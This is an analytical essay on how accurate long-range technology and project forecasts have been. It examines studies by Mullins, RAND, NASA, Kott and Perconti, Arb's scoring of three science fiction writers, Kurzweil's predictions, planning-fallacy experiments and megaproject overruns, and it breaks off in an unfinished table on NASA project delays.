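Assuming that Mullins classed everything in the two NASA volumes as technology, those volumes contain 65 of the 128 technology forecasts and 34 of the 47 successes. The other technology forecasts succeeded about 21% of the time, the rate Mullins estimates for a random guess.

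Four of Mullins's coding categories are too closely tied to particular documents to compare methods fairly. Forecasts from trends in numerical data succeeded 48% of the time, and forecasts from expert opinion 16%. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, so the comparison can hardly separate the effect of the method from that of RAND's choice of topics. Mullins also concludes that every method beat random guessing, but the expert forecasts scored slightly below the random guess. The statistical test checked only whether a method was worse than guessing, and finding no evidence of that does not show that the method was better.

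Mullins had worked on an earlier study of about 300 technology forecasts, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which found that forecasts looking further ahead were less accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army's research laboratory, reports that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded in that study, but only 14% of longer ones. In Mullins's later data, forecasts ten years ahead did no better than those more than twenty years ahead (34% against 36%). The 30% rule helps long forecasts by giving them more years of leeway, but the earlier study used the same rule, so the disagreement probably comes from the choice of documents.

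### Were the forecasts as often early as late?

Mullins reports that long-term forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, and Fye and colleagues had found the same for technology. On average, the events in Mullins's data happened about a year earlier than predicted, and the typical miss in either direction was about six years. These results seem to contradict the idea that forecasters are generally too optimistic.

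But the average covers only the 236 forecasts, out of 423, that have a signed error. If about half of those 236 events came late, at least 28% of all the forecasts were too optimistic. If the other 187 were all late as well, the share would be 72%. The true figure is somewhere in between, because some of the 187 have no date for reasons other than lateness.

Mullins's database includes many forecasts about space. Here are some from RAND's 1964 study and from NASA's *A Forecast of Space Technology*, written in 1975 and published in 1976.

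| Forecast | Predicted for | Outcome when Mullins's team checked | Signed error in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: universal satellite system | 1984 | Global coverage in 1969 | −15 |
| RAND: permanent Moon base | 1984 | Not built | None |
| RAND: crewed flight past Mars | 1984 | Nobody had gone | None |
| RAND: nuclear rocket engines available | 1984 | Not available | None |
| NASA: rover on Mars, or on a moon of Jupiter or Saturn | 1990–1993 | Mars, 1997 | +5.5 |
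| NASA: laser link between satellites | 2000 | 2007 | +7 |
| NASA: shuttle flights at $180 per kilogram | 2000 | Never; the shuttle retired in 2011 | None |
| NASA: life support that recycles everything for large crews | 2000 | Not achieved | None |
| NASA: cheap, reusable heavy rockets that land vertically | 1975–2000 | Rocket existed by 2018, but not at low cost | None |

The Moon base and the Mars flight will both be at least 43 years late if they do not happen before the end of 2026, but neither affects the average, which covers only the 19 events with dates. Those events came an average of 6.3 years earlier than forecast, which makes the expert forecasts, almost all from the RAND panel, look like the most cautious in the study. Another 39 expert forecasts have no date.

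The statistical analysis used 36 forecasts from the NASA document. The 25 whose events had happened had a median signed error of zero, but ranking the other 11 as the latest moves the median to about five years late. Some of that lateness comes from the scoring, because Mullins measures a forecast for "1975 to 2000" from the midpoint. An event in 1992 therefore counts as 4.5 years late even though it falls within the range.

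Four of the 25 events had already happened when NASA made the forecasts. One was high-powered laser technology on Earth, which NASA expected in 1985 and Mullins's team dated to 1964, an error of −21 years. NASA's engineers would hardly have predicted something that had existed for a decade, so they must have meant something more advanced. Without those four forecasts, the median is nearly seven years late.

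Some early errors have nothing to do with technology. In 1990, the populations of North America and China reached the levels predicted for 2000, giving two errors of −10 years. Forecasters had underestimated population growth, but in the average these errors offset those for inventions that arrived late.

Mullins excluded 12 extreme errors from the analysis. Nine of the 12 events came earlier than forecast, and restoring all 12 would move the average from one year early to nearly two, so the exclusion does not hide a tendency toward late arrivals. Several of the nine had already happened when the forecast was made, including the bazooka and the first industrial robots, which General Motors was using in 1961.

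The team also made at least one dating mistake. NASA forecast that the United States would be able to land a payload on Mars in 2000. The team dated this to the Pathfinder landing of 1997, which gave an error of −3 years and made the forecast a success. But the two Viking landers had already reached Mars in 1976, so the correct error is −24 years, which would make the forecast a failure and the thirteenth extreme case.

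Mullins's result therefore applies only to events that happened. When a predicted event happens, it may be about as likely to come early as late, but many predicted machines have never arrived, so technology forecasters may still be over-optimistic.

### Panels of experts in the United States and Japan

RAND's study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) surveyed 82 experts, about half of whom had no connection with RAND. Mullins's team checked 61 of the forecasts and found that about one in six succeeded, the lowest success rate of any document with more than 15 checked forecasts.

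The panel expected some developments too early and others too late. Time's *The Futurists* reported that the panel's members agreed there would be a permanent Moon base long before 2000 and that people would have landed on Mars. They also expected controlled nuclear fusion to be a source of energy by 2000. But they expected advances in satellites later than they came, and they thought the world's population would reach 5.1 billion in 2000, though it did so in 1988.

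Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, reviews Gordon and Helmer's study for RAND but does not give it an overall score. Bauman credits the panel with predicting artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation. One panellist expected armies to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground, and Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the other experts did not reject the idea. The panel also predicted that the world's population would reach eight billion by 2100, but it passed that number in 2022.

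Some results depended a good deal on how the scorers interpreted vague words. The panel predicted that regional weather control would be past the experimental stage by 2000. Mullins's team dated this to 1971, when a rain-making programme was running in Texas, although scientists still dispute whether such programmes work. A forecast that many people would call wrong was therefore scored as coming true 29 years early.

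Other verdicts have changed since 2018. The panel expected that doctors could correct hereditary defects through molecular engineering by 2000, and Mullins's team found no approved treatment. In 2023, regulators approved the first treatment using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for sickle-cell disease. If that counts as fulfilling the forecast, its signed error is +23 years.

Japan's government has run similar surveys since 1971, asking large numbers of experts when particular technologies will arrive. While preparing the ninth survey, its science policy institute, NISTEP, had 12 panels grade each topic in the first five as fully realized, partially realized or not realized. NISTEP had also published an assessment of the first two surveys with the sixth. It compared how many topics came true with how important the experts had thought the topics were and when they had expected them to be realized.

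A score from the Japanese grades would not be comparable with Mullins's. The panels judged each topic's status at the time of assessment, so a technology that arrived ten years late could get the same grade as one that arrived on time. The score also depends heavily on whether partially realized topics count as realized.

### Army weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti reached the most favourable result. They searched for works from the 1990s that forecast military technology for 2020, and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, the output of an Army planning project, and a war novel by an intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements about ground warfare, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided". They left out statements that were too vague to assess or that concerned technologies too secret to judge from published information.

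Ten senior civilian scientists employed by the Army scored the forecasts. Each judged only the forecasts within their own expertise, and every forecast got at least four judgements. A forecast counted as right if someone in any technologically developed country was selling the system, was using it, even experimentally, or had finished it and proved it in tests. That last condition is level 8 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technological readiness. Kott and Perconti did not require level 9, which is success in real missions, because whether a weapon sees combat depends on politics.

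Judges could give partial credit, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by giving more weight to the most knowledgeable. They calculated three scores.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average credit | 0.76 |
| Share of forecasts with at least half credit | 81% |
| Share that pointed to a promising area of research | 89% |

The 89% figure is the least informative, because a weapon can be a promising area of research for decades without working. Fusion power and crewed flights to Mars would also meet that standard. The average of 0.76 is better evidence, though the judges worked for the institution whose planning the forecasts were meant to help. Kott was the chief scientist of its laboratory, and Perconti was the director. They published in July 2018, before the deadline, so the final score could have been somewhat higher.

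When a source said that a technology was possible if research went well, Kott and Perconti scored the statement as an unconditional prediction that the technology would exist. Mullins excluded such statements. If the Army study had excluded them too, its average would probably have been even higher.

### Why the scores differ

The four main studies scored different things.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
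|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts on many subjects, ten or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | About 35% |
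| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | Working system anywhere by the deadline | 0.76 on average |

Mullins's figures show roughly how much the scoring rule matters. At least 248 of the 435 predicted events (57%) had happened by 2018, but only 35% had happened inside the window. Most of the difference is events that came too early or too late to count. Kott and Perconti's rule would have counted all the early arrivals as correct, including the satellite system that came 15 years before RAND's date.

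The stage of development being forecast also matters. Kott and Perconti ask only whether a working system exists, which is closest to the demonstration stage. Kahn and Wiener often predicted more than a working system, such as missile defence that was also "inexpensive".

Researchers who score adoption do not always find large errors. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast, a forecasting project that asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its director reported in 2013 that ten-year forecasts were typically no more than about three years off. But TechCast apparently relied on expert opinion to decide whether a technology had reached 30%, so its check was less independent than Mullins's.

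The choice of forecasts also affects the score. Kott and Perconti looked for sources with specific technical claims, and people who make such claims may know more about the subject. They note that their score resembles one from a 1981 exercise on American mental health care, in which experts sorted 18 scenarios into nine that would happen and nine that would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right 30 years later. Someone tossing coins would do that well about one time in twenty, so the exercise is weak evidence of skill at forecasting that far ahead.

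All four studies start from published forecasts and check whether the events happened, so they cannot count inventions that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than any problem with their judges, because an army that fails to foresee a weapon may face it in battle. Because missed inventions don't lower the score, a forecaster could score 100% by predicting only a few safe things.

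### Information and physical technologies

Kott and Perconti sorted their statements into seven categories and then compared two groups of them.

| Category | Average credit |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| **Information technologies together (38 statements)** | **0.87** |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
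| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |
| **Physical technologies together (43 statements)** | **0.65** |

If half credit or more counts as right, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical forecasts were right. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries. If only more than half credit counts, the totals fall to 32 and 27, and the gap would arise by chance about once in 30 tries.

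A small part of the gap arises because the study included forecasts that contradicted each other. One source predicted that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms, while others predicted an aircraft-mounted laser and an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship. At least one forecast in each pair had to be wrong, and all four are in the physical group. Allowing for those two unavoidable misses raises the physical average only to about 0.68.

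Other collections also suggest that forecasts about computing and information were more accurate. Albright found that 80% of forecasts about computers and communication succeeded, compared with at most about half in other fields. Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, though their data could not explain why. Of the two NASA volumes in Mullins's study, the one subtitled *Management of Information* had 19 successes among 28 checked forecasts, while the one on space technology generally had 15 among 37. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty, and the volumes also used different methods, so this comparison is supporting evidence at best.

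Albright's explanation is that computing had steady trends to follow. The number of components on a chip was already doubling regularly when Kahn and Wiener wrote, and costs were falling. Cheaper components let more people experiment, and their inventions paid for further improvement. Albright advises forecasters to look for similar trends in other fields.

That advice is hard to follow, because a forecaster has to know which trends will last. By 1967 aircraft had also been getting faster for sixty years, but no airliners except Concorde and its Soviet rival have flown faster since. Hardware trends did not make every computing forecast accurate either. RAND's experts expected computers to make some management decisions by 1984, and expected "high-IQ machines" by 2000. Mullins's team found neither when they checked in the 2010s, and software that could plausibly be called either arrived only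 in the 2020s.

Physical machines also face limits that information technology does not. Engineers can shrink a circuit and it will still work, but an aircraft has to be big enough to carry its passengers, and a gun has to deliver enough energy to do damage. Hall found a similar split between energy-intensive technologies and computing. Kott and Perconti's results fit this view, since forecasts about guided missiles and mortar rounds, which depend on sensors and electronics, scored higher than forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets. But each category has only a few statements, and the pairs of contradictory forecasts lowered the score for visible targets.

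Lack of customers cannot explain the whole gap. Kott and Perconti required only that a system be finished and tested, not that armies had bought it in quantity, and physical technologies still did worse. Demand may still matter indirectly, because governments and companies are reluctant to pay to develop a machine they do not expect to buy. The electromagnetic gun could be late for either reason.

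The forecasters may also have been bolder about physical technologies. Large companies were already using computers in 1967, so predicting that their use would spread was much safer than predicting human hibernation. None of the studies measured how difficult each forecast looked at the time, so part of the gap could reflect what people chose to predict rather than how predictable the technologies were. To separate the two, researchers would need probabilities that several people gave for each forecast when it was made.

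Even so, physical technologies averaged 0.65 in the Army study, much better than the record of the plans for Moon bases and flights to Mars. The Army's forecasters were mostly describing improvements to weapons that governments were already paying to develop, and meeting their deadline required only a tested system, not a working fleet.

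## Scored records of individual futurists

In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, tried to measure how difficult the forecasts of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, had looked when they made them. None of the institutional studies measured this. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and a common reply was that people who make claims about the distant future have a poor record.

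### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. He remembered hearing the three writers called the "Big Three" of science fiction and chose them without comparing their records with anyone else's. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Arb left out their fiction, gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and searched them for predictions by hand and with pattern-matching software. Spicer writes in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025) that the work took about eight person-weeks and that Arb used workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

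The scorers marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous (including near misses). They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky then counted only predictions with horizons of at least 30 years.

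| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate if ambiguous cases fail | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He wrote that you could call the three together "mediocre" but not "hopeless". Leech (2022) reached much the same conclusion in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*: "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

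Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. Across the three writers, 51% of the predictions about capabilities came true (110 of 216), compared with 35% of those about effects (61 of 173). The gap is too large to be an accident of sampling, and it appears in all three writers' records.

The difficulty ratings are less convincing. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on their difficult predictions than on their others, which is odd if the ratings measure difficulty. The scorers knew the outcomes, and a prediction that came true can look more prescient than one that failed. There are also few enough predictions that chance could explain the pattern.

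### Their predictions about space

Karnofsky's totals do not separate space from other subjects, so comparing them requires looking at individual predictions. Clarke correctly predicted in 1950 that uncrewed craft would make the first surveys of the planets without trying to land. He was also right in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth. But in 1949 he expected "robot explorers dotted all over Mars" by 1983, and by then only the two Viking landers had worked on the surface for any length of time.

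Heinlein's space predictions were mostly about people, and they did worse. In a 1950 article he described elderly people retiring to the Moon for their health. In 1966 he wrote that space travel would be cheap by the end of the century. Karnofsky had the impression that Heinlein made many outlandish predictions about space travel and got easy ones right by predicting that impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. As with the Space Task Group's plans, the predictions about satellites and probes did much better than those about passengers.

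### One prediction, two verdicts

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, but that a crewed expedition would be "in the works". Arb marked this as right, and Karnofsky considered it a bullseye. The first half is correct. In 2014 NASA hoped to send people to Mars in the 2030s but had no funded mission to do it, and Mars One was advertising a trip but had no rocket. If "in the works" means that somebody was building the expedition, the second half was wrong.

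Heinlein's article also said that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery) and would be yours "when you pay for it". Arb's scorer read this as a prediction of commercial trips to other planets and marked it wrong. The novelist John C. Wright (2007), in *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, read it as a statement that no technical obstacle remained. He gave it a B because robots had visited the planets and governments had chosen not to pay for sending people. Wright's test was whether the opposite prediction would now look absurd, and here he took the opposite to be that no rocket would ever leave the atmosphere. Almost any vague prediction passes a test like that. Even so, only two of his first eight grades for Heinlein were an A or a B, and four were a D.

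The surrounding text can settle some of these disputes. "Space travel we will have", Heinlein wrote in the same article, "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Sputnik flew seven years later and Yuri Gagarin eleven, but Arb marked the prediction wrong because the passage is about the old people on the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary passengers.

Arb made the opposite mistake with Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked the prediction right, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. It paid for corrections, and changed its verdict to ambiguous after a reader objected. Heinlein wrote in 1980 that such a system "ought to be built", so he evidently thought it did not yet exist.

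Scorers also have to decide what counts as a prediction. One entry that Arb marked right is a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less exciting. Another says that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity. The software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed Arb's scores, would have left out both, because questions are not predictions and a statement that something "may" happen cannot turn out false. Spicer asked language models to repeat part of Arb's work, using a 1984 newspaper article by Asimov about the year 2019. On repeated runs, the more consistent model found 12 to 17 predictions in the same text. In a typical run Spicer could match ten of them with Arb's, and seven of the ten received the same score, though the model generally scored more harshly than Arb.

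### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, is the futurist whose record people have argued about most. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 of them (78%) entirely correct. He called another 12 "essentially correct" because they were only a few years away, which brought the total to 86%. He rated 17 partially correct and three wrong. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports another of his own counts, in which 102 of 108 predictions (94%) were correct or essentially correct.

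Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who found none of the existing assessments satisfactory, recruited volunteers to check the same book. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the text into 172 predictions, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, gave harsher ratings. In 2020, another 34 volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Luu scored a shorter list, compiled by Wikipedia's editors, that included predictions for several dates up to 2019.

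| Judge | Predictions | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108, for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147, for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's second group | Same book, for 2009 | 30% true or weakly true |
| 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | About 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59, for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

The judges disagreed partly about which stage of a technology Kurzweil had predicted. He counted telephones that translate between languages as a success because he had shown a prototype in 2008 and an iPhone application for Spanish and English went on sale in October 2009. Luu asked whether people could really talk to each other that way, and marked a similar prediction wrong because machine translation of speech was close to useless in 2010. In 2017 Kurzweil told Fortune that his forecast of self-driving cars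 by 2009 was "not completely wrong", since experimental ones existed.

He was similarly generous about computers "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", counting music players and phones that people carried in their pockets. He also said three-dimensional chips were in common use, although he cited analysts who expected one major type to reach only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

How a scorer divides up the text also affects the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so a failed forecast about roads scored 50%. Armstrong had told the volunteers not to penalise trivial predictions, and gave "Computers will get faster" as an example of a true one.

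Luu's 7% comes from the opposite policy. He scored a prediction with several parts as wrong if any part failed, and left out predictions too vague to judge. He also objects to the 2020 results because they count individual judgements. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 (3%) came out as "true", compared with 12% of the individual judgements. But averaging pulls both high and low ratings toward the middle, so only 32 predictions (30%) came out as "false", compared with about half of the judgements. Luu has a better case against the 2009 figures, because Armstrong had few volunteers and most of them rated only some of the predictions.

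Other futurists who score themselves get results like Kurzweil's. Andy Hines, in *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, judged 66% of his own group's forecasts from the 1990s correct and another 22% essentially correct. He also reports a score of about 67% from Edward Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society. People who score their own forecasts have the advantage of knowing what they meant, but they can also interpret a forecast in whichever way came true.

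Karnofsky judges Kurzweil's record "too aggressive overall, but with some notable hits". One hit was his 1980s prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. Some of his misses were errors of timing. For example, he expected computers to make their own art and music in every field by 2019. Luu marked that wrong in 2022, but programs that generate pictures and songs from a written request have since become common.

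His forecasts about the body have been less accurate. The 2020 volunteers unanimously judged five predictions false, all of them about virtual reality so convincing that people would mistake it for physical presence or prefer it to touch. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029. The target date had slipped 18 years in 15, and if it keeps slipping at that rate, the prediction will never come true.

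### What a success rate can show

Luu found Kurzweil on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, which he used to avoid choosing the people himself. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies, made few predictions that had come due, and Luu found none that were right. In 1981 O'Neill expected that by about 2010 there would be many space colonies, with new ones under construction every year. The predictions of others, such as Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score.

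These scores cannot be compared with Asimov's 44%, because Luu refused to score many of the kinds of statements that Arb accepted. Comparisons within one study are safer. Under Arb's rules, Heinlein got 1 of 17 difficult predictions right, while Asimov and Clarke together got 24 of 45. That is good evidence that Asimov and Clarke were better forecasters, or at least more careful about what they predicted.

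It is harder to say whether any of them beat chance, because nobody knows what success rate chance would produce. It would be below 50%, since almost every event that someone could invent at random will fail to happen. For that reason, Armstrong considered even a 30% success rate well above chance. But by the volunteers' judgements, a sceptic who had rejected all of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 would have been right about two-thirds of the time and scored better than Kurzweil, without knowing which of the predicted inventions were coming.

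Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that a fairer test would be to ask non-experts which of a futurist's new predictions they agree with, then check ten years later whether the futurist had done better than they had. One reader, who read Kurzweil's book at school when it came out, remembered marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. Even such a test would understate Kurzweil's contribution, since agreeing with an idea is easier than thinking of it.

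Karnofsky did not ask Arb to record how confident the writers were. He argues that past forecasters may have been badly overconfident and still have had ideas worth hearing. He also notes that interesting predictions often succeed 40–50% of the time, as Kahn and Wiener's did. But someone deciding how much to spend based on a forecast needs good calibration as well as interesting ideas.

Fame also distorts the sample. Karnofsky chose the Big Three because they were famous for their stories, but one reply to his post pointed out that science fiction ages badly when its future looks ridiculous, so writers with poor foresight may be less likely to become classics. Asimov was also well known as a futurologist, so the three may be better forecasters than the typical science fiction writer. Luu's list could be biased the other way, because bold claims make futurists famous whether or not they come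 true.

### Habits of better and worse forecasters

Luu thinks the poor forecasters shared several habits. They applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject and knew most of those subjects only superficially. They also treated a favoured technology as the answer to everything and did not study their own failures. He found better forecasters among people who knew a field in detail. The programmer Steve Yegge got about four and a half of nine predictions right in a 2004 essay on computing, and Microsoft employees anticipated in internal memos of the 1990s how the web browser would become a platform for other software.

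Dixon's telephone forecast supports Luu's argument. Dixon correctly expected the price of a phone line to fall and concluded that homes would have many lines by 2005, but people wanted mobile phones instead. Kurzweil extrapolated ever-faster growth in computing power when, according to Luu, undergraduate courses already taught that the methods behind that growth were nearing their limits.

But Luu chose his better forecasters because he remembered them being right, and he says this could bias the comparison. They also had easier tasks. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, and the Microsoft memos had no dates, so Luu could not score them in the same way. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. He won one bet, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by a month.

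Several of the others forecast poorly despite their expertise. Kaku based his book on interviews with more than 150 scientists. O'Neill was a physicist who paid unusual attention to why earlier futurists had failed. He concluded, among other things, that they had underestimated spaceflight, but his correction moved his own forecasts in the wrong direction. Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a typewriter that took dictation, and he wrongly predicted one by 1985.

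Heinlein's record is the hardest to reconcile with the advice to learn from mistakes. He published reviews of his 1950 predictions in 1966 and 1980, and admitted that he had fallen "flat on [his] face" in predicting a revolution in housing, but he still had the worst record of the three writers Arb scored. His forecasts about space did improve. In 1980 he described the colonies and the Moon base that could exist by 2000, then wrote that the American space programme would most likely continue to dwindle.

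## Experiments on planning and the records of finished projects

Engineers, officials and students often predict how long their own work will take. Their errors are easier to measure than those of futurists, who mostly predict what other people will build, because a thesis or a railway has a planned completion date and an actual one. Such projects usually finish late. In 1977 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried to explain why people who know this still underestimate how long their own projects will take.

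### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, used the example of a publisher estimating the sales of a new novel. The publisher knows details such as its author and plot, and may also know how many copies novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on the details of the case at hand, even when those are scanty, and neglect the record of similar cases. This leads to the *planning fallacy*, in which people underestimate how long their own projects will take, as scientists and writers do even after years of missing their schedules.

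Psychologists now call it the *inside view* when a forecaster works through the steps of the plan and adds up the time, and the *outside view* when the forecaster asks how long similar projects took.

The inside view can mislead people even when each step of the plan is realistic. A building will be ready on time only if the materials arrive, the workers do not strike and the weather is normal. If ten independent problems could each delay the work, and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 65%. Planners see ten unlikely problems and conclude that a delay is unlikely. Safety margins are seldom large enough, because people start from their original estimate and adjust it too little.

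### Students and their own dates

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross ran the best-known experiments on the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), they asked Canadian university students to predict when they would finish various tasks and then recorded when they did.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis, best guess | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
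| Honours thesis, if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |
| School assignments | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |

These averages understate the delays because they leave out four of the 37 thesis students, who had still not handed in their work two semesters later. An average signed error leaves out unresolved forecasts in the same way. The predictions did contain some information, since students who expected to take longer generally did.

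In the experiment with everyday tasks, the researchers told some students that their predictions would be checked. Those students were just as optimistic, so they were not merely trying to look good. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing their school assignments by the predicted time, but only 37% did.

In another experiment, 78 students thought aloud while they made their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and only 1% were about earlier problems with similar tasks. When asked, most could remember being late, but they tended to blame something temporary and specific to that task.

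Buehler and colleagues then tested whether the outside view would help. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group predicted when they would finish. A second group recalled when they usually finished such assignments before predicting. A third group also worked out the date they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen.

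| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by their own date | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Applied the past to this exercise | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering past experience did not remove the optimism unless people also applied it to the task. The third group's predictions were still no more accurate, because they were too late about as often as they were too early. The researchers also could not tell whether past experience had made the difference or whether imagining a slower course of events would have had the same effect.

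Other students who predicted when members of the first group would finish made the opposite mistake. They expected the work to take 8.5 days on average, which was 1.7 days too long. They thought much more about past lateness and possible obstacles than the people doing the work did, but their predictions were no more accurate. Knowing only that projects tend to run late can lead people to overestimate how long one will take.

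These experiments also give some support to Musk's reason for setting tight deadlines. Students with two weeks to do the exercise finished after 9.1 days on average, and those with one week finished after 4.3. Making predictions more realistic had no detectable effect on when the students finished. A manager could therefore set an early deadline for the staff and give investors a later, more realistic forecast.

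The students' errors are only a rough guide to engineering projects. An hour-long exercise takes a week because people put it off, while a new rocket also runs into problems that nobody foresaw. But *Backward planning*, a later paper on predicting completion times, cites several studies that found the same optimism in personal, academic and work tasks.

### Railways, roads and dams

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford, has collected the largest data set on big projects. Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, reports that nine in ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, go over budget. On average, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast and road projects 20.4% more. Preliminary figures show that dams took 45% longer than planned on average. Overruns have not shrunk in the 70 years for which comparable data exist.

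Forecasts of how many people would use the projects were also poor. Rail lines attracted 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that twelve urban rail projects cost, on average, 40.3% more than forecast and carried 47.8% less traffic. A line with those averages would cost about 2.7 times as much to build per passenger as forecast. The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France works well, but it cost 80% more to build than planned and has earned half the expected revenue.

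Later figures show a higher share of projects finishing on budget, but fewer than one in five of those also finish on time. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, summarising their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, say that nearly 48% of big projects finish on budget, 8.5% finish on budget and on time, and 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. The share on budget is probably higher because these figures cover a broader mix of projects than the billion-dollar ones. Alexander Budzier, Flyvbjerg's Oxford colleague, gave the same 0.5% for more than 22,000 projects in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

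Outsiders cannot easily check these results because the database is not freely accessible. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, accepts that the forecasts were systematically wrong but disputes Flyvbjerg's conclusion that society often loses from the projects. The database counts users only in the first year of operation and leaves out running costs and wider benefits. Flyvbjerg argues that projects with too few users in the first year usually have too few later. In Välilä's simulations, projects with errors this large could still be worth building.

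### Delays in NASA's major projects

GAO publishes data on NASA's major projects, those that cost more than $250 million. NASA sets a baseline date for each project after its preliminary design, and that date already includes some spare time. In July 2026 GAO counted 18 projects in development, with a combined delay of 14 years.

That is less than ten months per project, but the average is misleading because it includes many projects that were not yet due. Twelve of the 18 have no recorded delay, and all twelve had baseline dates in 2027 or later. One of the twelve, an electric aircraft project, has a delay of zero because NASA cancelled it. Four projects had finished. A probe that studies the edge of the solar system launched three months early, and the other three were between 2.8 and 3.8 years late, so the four averaged 2.3 years late.

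The length of a delay also depends on the date auditors measure it from, because NASA sets a new baseline when a project goes badly wrong.

| Project | Original date | Latest new baseline | Actual or current date | Years late, original date | Years late, new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
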